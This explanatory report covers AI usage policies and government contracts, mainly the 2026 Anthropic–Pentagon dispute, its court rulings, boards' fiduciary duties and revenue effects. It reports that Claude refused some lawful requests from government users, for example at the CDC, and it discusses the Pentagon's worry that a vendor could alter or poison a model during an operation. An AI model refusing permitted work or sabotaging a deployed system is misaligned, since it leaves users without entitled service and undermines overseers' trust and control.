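# AI usage policies, government contracts and financial risk: what boards and investors are responsible for

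## How a usage policy becomes a financial risk, and who answers for it

An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Most of the rules are uncontroversial, such as bans on writing malware or running scams, and most customers never come up against them. The policy becomes a financial risk when a large customer wants something that a rule forbids, or when the company has no rule and somebody does harm with its product. The best-known dispute over a usage policy escalated in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on military use. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) responded with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from national-security procurement.

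Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is one example of such rules. It covers everyone who submits a request to Claude, including businesses that build products on Claude and people who reach it through a cloud company or a reseller. Each prohibition in the policy is a usage limit. Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to design weapons, write targeting software, or track people without their consent, and it counts facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as forms of tracking. Its staff monitor for violations, and the company may warn a customer, slow the service or cut it off. Automatic filters also block some outputs as the model produces them.

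Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its usage limits for a government customer if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page, gave the example in December 2025 of foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". The company said it weighed whether the model suited the task, what the law allowed the agency to do, whether the agency would keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards existed, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faced. The limits in a government contract are therefore negotiated, and they can be considerably looser than the public ones. The two limits that Anthropic insisted on with the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, are much narrower than its general ban on weapons work.

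### How a limit reaches a government buyer

Whether a vendor's limits bind an agency depends largely on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described the purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point, and the agency has to negotiate for broader use and often pay for it. Much the same is true when AI is sold as an add-on to office software, because changing the AI terms means reopening the whole software deal. Agencies that order from the central catalogue of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's general purchasing agency, get whatever terms GSA negotiated.

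The Pentagon used a different type of agreement in 2025, when it signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These "other transactions" fall outside the main federal procurement rules, so the two sides negotiate the terms. Tillipman argues more broadly that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that doing so is neither new nor improper.

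Intermediaries make a usage policy harder to apply. Anthropic (2024) wrote its policy into the terms for customers who reach Claude through Google's cloud, kept the right to update it, and required those customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. Under those terms, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but not the customer's content, and that data is of little help in detecting violations. On classified networks, users may reach the model through an integrator, a contractor that builds it into a larger system. Claude, for example, reached military users partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warned that in such arrangements the developer's agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model, because a separate commercial contract between developer and integrator may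 govern that use.

A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can place a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, between the model and the user. The classifier can prevent a breach, while a contract term gives the vendor a basis for a dispute afterward. If the contract allows all lawful purposes (anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor) and the classifier blocks a lawful request, somebody has to decide whether the contract or the classifier prevails. Tillipman could find no public contract language that answered this question.

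### Why governments object

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's position in a January 2026 AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language, another name for the all-lawful-purposes term, to every contract for AI services. He argued that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

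Another argument concerns democratic authority. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who objected to letting one private company set the rules for the US military. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has a say in who runs an AI company. Dependence on a vendor is the practical worry, because a company that sells cloud software keeps operating it after the sale and could in principle withdraw a model in the middle of an operation. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon preferred the all-lawful-purposes wording partly because it removes that risk.

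The government's case is weakest on the word "lawful", because under such a term the government is usually the first to interpret the law, and often the only one at the moment of use. A vendor can dispute that interpretation, but resolving the dispute may take months or years. Congress has set few substantive rules on military uses of AI, which an essay in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, cited as a reason for legislation. The essay also raised a problem for supporters of vendor limits, which is that if one company holds firm, the government will buy an unrestricted model from another. A sceptical investor could conclude that the company gives up revenue without making anyone safer. That argument is weaker if the government cannot easily replace the vendor, and in October 2026 Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate substitute for Claude.

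Civilian agencies have taken a somewhat different approach. GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". After industry objected, the June draft limited the licence to each contract's purposes, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. The final version took effect on 19 October. It overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

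The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, and vendors must give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). So the government wants to keep some guardrails in place, at least on the civilian side.

### What a limit can cost

The most direct loss is the contract, which is also the easiest to measure because it usually has a stated ceiling. The loss of future contracts is harder to estimate. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can spread well beyond military systems. A vendor that cannot meet them may therefore face the same requirements from other public buyers.

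A company that sells to the Pentagon may have to remove a banned product from its own work, and may stop using it altogether to be safe. After a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The vendor can therefore lose sales that the government never ordered anyone to cancel.

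Commercial customers with no military business may grow wary too. They might fear that the vendor's troubles will interrupt their service, or that officials will think less of them for dealing with it. Usama Fayyad, a data scientist at Northeastern University, predicted in the university's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* that many enterprises would hesitate to deal with a company wearing a "scarlet letter". Anthropic later warned prospective shareholders about this danger, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reported.

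Investors and lenders react to all of this before it shows up in revenue. An investor who expects lost sales will offer less for the shares, and a lender may ask for a higher interest rate or refuse the loan. Regulators can add to the cost, because the government that buys from a company also licenses its exports and enforces the law against it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was sending technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, while the Pentagon was still moving its work off Claude. The timing does not prove that one dispute caused the other, but investors have to account for that possibility when they value the company.

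### What the absence of a limit can cost

A company that sets no usage limits, or does not enforce the ones it sets, takes on different risks, most obviously misuse. When a customer does harm with a model, the vendor pays to investigate, repair its safeguards and reassure everyone else. A usage limit gives the vendor a contractual ground for cutting the customer off. Without one, the vendor may have to choose between continuing to serve the customer and breaking its own agreement.

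People harmed by a model may sue the company that made it, and shareholders may sue if the company told them its safeguards were better than they were. Even a successful defence involves legal fees and takes up managers' time.

Staff and consumers can react within days. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepted broader military terms, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store, according to Tillipman. Neither reaction translates directly into dollars, because employees who sign a letter may not resign and an app ranking measures downloads, many of them free. Still, AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, and losing a few can hurt more than losing a mid-sized customer.

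A use that is lawful for an American agency may break the law in another country where the company sells the same model, and a foreign regulator has no reason to defer to the company's agreement with that agency. American states are active as well. Crowell & Moring reported that New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws.

These two sets of costs are hard to compare because the cost of keeping a limit tends to come early and can be partly quantified, while the cost of having none may come years later or never, and could be very large. A board that looks only at figures it can put in a spreadsheet will probably favour the contract. That preference reflects a bias in the method and is weak evidence of which choice is better for the company.

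### Who decides, and who answers

In most companies, management writes the usage policy and negotiates the contracts, and the board of directors oversees management. Anthropic, OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires the board to manage the company or direct those who do. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) states that the shareholders' investment is at risk, but the directors run the business. Shareholders therefore influence a usage policy mostly through the board.

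| Who | What they can do about a usage limit | How they answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Set the policy, negotiate exceptions, enforce the rules | The board can dismiss them |
| Board | Approve or overrule management's choice, hire and fire executives | Shareholders can vote directors out, or sue over bad faith or conflicts of interest |
| Controlling shareholder | Elect and replace directors | Its own stake loses value; courts may look harder at deals in which it has a private interest |
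| Ordinary shareholders | Vote on directors and some major transactions, put forward shareholder proposals (requests for a vote at the annual meeting, usually not binding), sue, sell | They can lose what they invested |
| Private investors, before a stock-market listing | Bargain in advance for board seats, vetoes or information; sell only if they can find a buyer and the company's rules allow it | They can lose what they invested |

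The business judgment rule makes it hard for shareholders to win a suit over a board's decision about a usage limit. Under the rule, courts presume that directors acted properly and normally do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors without conflicts of interest. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the rule applies even if the decision turns out badly. Suppose a board turns down a $200 million contract to keep a limit, and the company's value falls. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder who sues needs evidence that the directors did not inform themselves, acted in bad faith or had some other improper reason such as self-dealing. Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* traces this standard to the Delaware case of that name. The same presumption protects a board that drops the limit, takes the contract and then loses consumers.

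The law gives boards wide but limited discretion. Directors may not have the company break the law for profit. They must critically review the important information before they decide, although Delaware courts generally intervene only over gross negligence. A company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The business judgment rule applies only if the board made a decision. A board that never considered the matter is judged under the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to monitor central risks. Bafus, Bell and Grasso warn in *AI in the Boardroom* that sustained oversight failures can make directors personally liable.

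Investors who cannot set the policy depend on the company to tell them about its consequences. Whether the company must disclose a fact depends mainly on whether it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. Materiality depends on both the amount of money at stake and any effects on the rest of the business. A two-year contract with a $200 million ceiling brings in at most $100 million a year on average, which is 10% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue and 0.2% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might reasonably treat the loss of the contract as minor but still have to disclose the dispute if it threatens business with other customers.

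"Material" also means material to investors. A prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public, is written for potential buyers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic's prospectus listed both the Pentagon and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as dangers. Yet Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everybody else, and called for a second document to cover them. Harm to outsiders may never become a cost to shareholders, so disclosure rules written for investors are a poor way to find it.

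The people who choose a usage limit are rarely the only ones who bear its consequences. An executive's decision may cost shareholders money, force a contractor to rebuild its software, or affect a soldier or a person under surveillance. The questions in each case are who made the decision, what its consequences were, and who bore them.

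## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a contract lost over two usage limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. In March 2025 they had also begun using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. These details come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling on the dispute. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

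By January 2026, the terms for Claude Gov allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the model picks a target and launches the strike. The Pentagon's records from before March 2026 contain no supply-chain concern about Anthropic.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

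In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept a term allowing Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. From December until early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael.

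Amodei based his case mostly on the state of the technology. He thought Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he worried that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This argument has little to do with reliability, and the Pentagon had more reason to resist it, because it implies that a vendor may forbid something Congress has left legal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

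Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never claim a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

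At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

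The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each based on a different statute. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer soon gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks.

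Accounts differ on when the contract ended. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary of the case, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. Government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and the judge there said this was because of her injunction.

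### The two statutes

Hegseth's letters cited 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Congress wrote Section 3252 after the Pentagon warned around 2010 that a global technology industry exposed it to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, such as one used for intelligence, command or weapons. The Secretary may exclude a risky supplier from those systems, including as a subcontractor. In its 2012 instructions for the law, the Pentagon described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

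Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the blog Notice & Comment described as rarely used. It is broader in several ways. The head of any agency covered by the act can use it to bar both direct contracts and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. It doesn't mention an adversary, and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A supplier that openly builds restrictions into its product fits this wording more easily than a law about adversaries.

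The procedures also differ:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | The Secretary consults procurement officials. Pentagon rules also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. | The agency head notifies the supplier and lets it respond. |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. | The same two findings, plus a statement of which procurement actions the agency may take. |
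| Other duties | The Secretary tells congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not do. | In urgent cases the agency head may act first, then must notify the supplier as soon as practicable. |
| Court | Anthropic sued in a federal trial court, the Northern District of California. | Only the D.C. Circuit can review the action, and the supplier has 60 days to file. |
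| Latest ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

### What contractors may still do

Hegseth's post was much broader than his letters. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses Claude to run a customer-service chatbot. Read literally, the post would have barred that company from supplying the military. The letter under Section 3252 applied only to products and services for the Pentagon's national-security systems.

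At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that he knew of no statute that would authorise it. When asked why Hegseth had published it, he said, "I don't know." But the government declined to accept a court order blocking the ban, saying the Pentagon was still assessing the situation.

The Justice Department also told the court that the Section 3252 designation was narrow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. It said contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

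Contractors have reason to be careful with that last concession, because it concerned only Section 3252. The designation under Section 4713 stayed in force, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the designation blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The chief information officer's memo likewise applied the removal order to all contracts with defence companies. A contractor can therefore use Claude for its own commercial business, but using it on Pentagon work is risky at best. Trade associations told the California court that they did not know whether the Pentagon would reject a finished product containing code that Claude had already written.

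### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a final decision. She noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a vendor with terms it liked better. The legal question was whether the government could do more. Her order (Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026) blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, but expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

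On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, including unconstitutional retaliation. Summary judgment means that she found no factual dispute that needed a trial. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

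The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, so the main issue was its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that the refusal to sign would have been enough by itself to justify the designation. Lin disagreed, partly because the same two limits had applied for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling Anthropic untrustworthy. She also pointed to the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms. If that was the real fear, signing would not have removed it, and the refusal to sign could hardly explain the designation.

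Lin then examined Michael's written claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot see, alter or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict this and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin observed that many software suppliers could do that if they wanted to.

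The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Section 3252 and its own rules require. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing a milder measure. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, and not from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin separately found that the government violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

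Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no part in the ban. But she decided to make the injunction permanent and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where on 8 April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict. From then on the wider bans were blocked, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stayed in force.

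The same panel heard arguments on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September.

Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

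Lin had looked at similar incidents and considered them much less serious. She described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, questioned the use of Claude. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection before it acted against the company.

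The D.C. Circuit also rejected both constitutional claims. The majority held that prompt notice followed by a fair chance to contest the exclusion satisfied due process. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more AI regulation.

The courts disagreed partly because they had to decide different questions. Section 4713 is the broader law, and the D.C. Circuit was not ruling on the President's order or the ban on commercial activity, which were the hardest measures to defend. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the difference in statutes does not explain that.

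Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In its summary, she argues that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is presumably an error for "did not", since the majority had ruled that the risk was covered. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition also relies on the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision.

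The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a decision to rehear the case would not determine who wins.

### How strong each side's case is

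The Pentagon's best argument is that an officer cannot be certain in advance how Claude's values will affect an unusual but lawful order. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of values before handing the model over, and the officer may find out their effect only during an operation. Testing reduces this uncertainty but is unlikely to remove it. The argument holds even if Claude has no hidden off switch. Michael also said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In a battle, even a cooperative vendor could take too long to respond to such a call.

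The argument is stronger when it rests on democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

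These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company but weaker reasons for a designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. The government answers that Claude also reaches the military through other companies' products, so ending the direct relationship would not have removed it. That is a fair point about how the Pentagon buys software, but Lin replied that the point never appeared in Michael's memo and that ordinary procurement rules appear to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

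Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse a contract term and publicly explain why without being punished for the explanation. Companies that build AI know things about its failures that officials and voters do not. If discussing those failures can get a company labeled a security risk, other vendors will probably keep quiet, and the government will hear less about the weaknesses of what it is buying.

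The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael thought a deal was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using it. An agency might reasonably use a model for cyber defence and still keep it away from weapons, but it would be strange to give that work to a company it believed might sabotage its software.

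On the evidence in the two rulings, the Pentagon had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of its own operations, including those its contractors run. It had no comparable case for the government-wide ban or for the attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' commercial business, an attempt its lawyers did not try to defend.

### What the rulings mean for other vendors

Both courts agree that a vendor cannot make the government accept limits on how it uses the vendor's product. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a vendor that refuses a term the agency considers essential risks losing the contract and, more seriously, being excluded from the agency's supply chain. Exclusion would also stop the vendor from selling to the Pentagon through an integrator.

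For now, the D.C. Circuit's September ruling matters more to vendors than the California one. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a Section 4713 designation, so a company cannot take the next case to a court more likely to rule in its favor. An agency choosing between the two statutes would also have good reason to pick the one that has survived a challenge. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, lawyers will have to base their advice on the September ruling.

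Four trade associations see a threat to the whole industry. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that the Pentagon used national security as a pretext in a disagreement over commercial terms, and that bypassing the established process destabilises government contracting. The associations' members sell to the government and have an interest in limiting its power over suppliers. Their worry is still reasonable, because it is not easy to tell from the September ruling which licence restrictions an agency could treat as a security risk.

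Vendors can reduce the danger somewhat. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention occurred because the agency was using a model built for the public, and a tailored version might have prevented them. A contract can also specify who approves an exception, and how quickly, so that nobody has to call the vendor during an operation. These steps would address some of the D.C. Circuit's concerns about reliability, but they might not have saved Anthropic's contract, because its two limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

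Companies have better protection for their commercial business and their public statements. The government has conceded that it lacks the authority to make military contractors drop a vendor altogether. The California ruling treats punishment for public criticism as unconstitutional, even when the criticism arises from a contract negotiation. In that case, Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic had turned hostile, relying on records of its courteous emails and offers to help with a transition.

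A court victory may come too late to save a company's government business. Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after it sued, but that order did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which took effect in March and was still in force in November. A board that keeps a usage limit over the Pentagon's objection should plan on losing that customer for at least as long as the litigation lasts.

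## What the dispute cost Anthropic

When Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, it asked for an emergency injunction, so it had to persuade a judge that waiting for a full ruling would do it lasting damage. Three executives estimated that damage in sworn declarations, which are the best record of what the company expected to lose. But Anthropic had good reason to make the harm look large, and the executives wrote the declarations within ten days of the ban.

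### What the executives forecast

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers stopped using Claude for Pentagon work but kept using it elsewhere. If many customers feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, he said, total revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Long passages of his declaration appear in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court; CFO Krishna Rao says*.

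Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion by then, and its revenue could not yet pay for the computing it needed to train new models. He described a spiral in which investors avoid a company losing customers, and customers avoid a company struggling to raise money.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector sales, expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year almost immediately from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If defence contractors also cut ties, he thought Anthropic could lose most or all of the $500 million or more a year it expected from public-sector customers in 2026. He was also considering sales in later years, as public-sector run-rate revenue had quadrupled between December and January and Anthropic had projected that this business would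 grow to several billion dollars within five years.

Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described individual deals:

- A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had hoped for more than $100 million in later sales from that relationship.
- Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble.
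- One customer paused a $15 million deal.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and gave the Pentagon situation as its reason.

Smith also cited $80 million in deals held up because the buyers wanted a right to cancel, and a sales meeting that a prospective customer called off. These figures may overlap, so adding them would probably count some deals twice. The $5 million loss from the halved contract can be verified, but a paused deal may still close, and the $100 million was only hoped for. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, but they may keep paying.

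### Why the larger estimate depended on how customers read the ban

Hegseth claimed far more in his post on X than in his formal letters, and Anthropic tried to get its customers to rely on the letters. After the post, Anthropic told them that the designation could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Its chief executive repeated on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected.

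Four days later, Rao warned a court that billions of dollars were at stake. This was compatible with Amodei's statement, because Amodei was describing what the law required, while Rao was predicting how frightened customers would react. A defence contractor might drop Claude altogether to be safe. Rao had some evidence that this was happening. A major investor told him that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude, and law firms were suggesting that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

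A simple calculation shows how the two estimates can be so far apart. The expected loss is the revenue at risk in each sales channel, multiplied by the probability of losing it, added up over all the channels:

Expected loss = R₁ × p₁ + R₂ × p₂ + … + Rₙ × pₙ

The example below uses Ramasamy's $150 million for Pentagon contracts. The next row is the rest of his $500 million, assuming that total included the Pentagon. Rao estimated that a broad reading would cost Anthropic 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors, and the example uses the midpoint. The other figures are invented for illustration.

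| Channel | Annual revenue at risk | Chance of loss, narrow reading | Expected loss | Chance of loss, broad reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | $150 million | 100% | $150 million | 100% | $150 million |
| Other public-sector customers | $350 million | 10% | $35 million | 90% | $315 million |
| Defence contractors' own use of Claude | $1 billion | 15% | $150 million | 75% | $750 million |
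| All other customers | $12 billion | 0% | $0 | 10% | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $13.5 billion | | $335 million | | $2.4 billion |

The narrow reading gives an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars and the broad one gives billions, as in Rao's declaration. Half of the larger total comes from customers with no connection to the Pentagon, although each has only a 10% chance of leaving. Each percentage point added to that chance raises the total by $120 million, nearly as much as all the Pentagon contracts together. The estimate is therefore extremely sensitive to how nervous ordinary businesses would become, which nobody could measure in March.

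Rao adjusted his estimate for how likely each customer was to read the ban in the broadest way. If half the customers in every channel of this example read it broadly and half narrowly, the expected loss is about $1.4 billion. The calculation covers only one year and leaves out Rao's spiral, in which one customer's departure makes the next more likely.

### What Anthropic lost in government

According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the government's purchasing agency, GSA, suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform on the day of President Trump's order. GSA had agreed only the previous August to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude on the day of the order. Within about a week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access, and the agency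 that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The California injunction removed the legal basis for most of this but did not require any agency to start buying again. Some federal use returned in April. News outlets reported that month that NASA, which had ended at least some of its access to Claude, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. That probably brought in less money than the use it replaced, because Anthropic was not charging national-security customers for help securing critical software.

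In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The Pentagon had an interest in showing that it could manage without Claude, and the share of workflows gives little idea of the money involved, since one may be a trivial office task and another a targeting system. The department also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. If it keeps to that, Anthropic is unlikely to recover its old position, even by winning in court.

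Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle. That share is low partly because the dispute led agencies to stop using Anthropic. It also leaves out Ramasamy's forecast of several billion dollars within five years. If that forecast was realistic, most of what Anthropic lost in government was business it had not yet won.

### What happened to the rest of the business

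Anthropic's total revenue grew rapidly during the dispute. Its run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It was roughly $14 billion in February, as Particle News reported, and passed $30 billion in April, according to Outlook Business. Run-rate figures annualise revenue from a short period and can overstate a growing company's annual revenue, but the quarterly revenue that Anthropic later disclosed shows a similar pattern.

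| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
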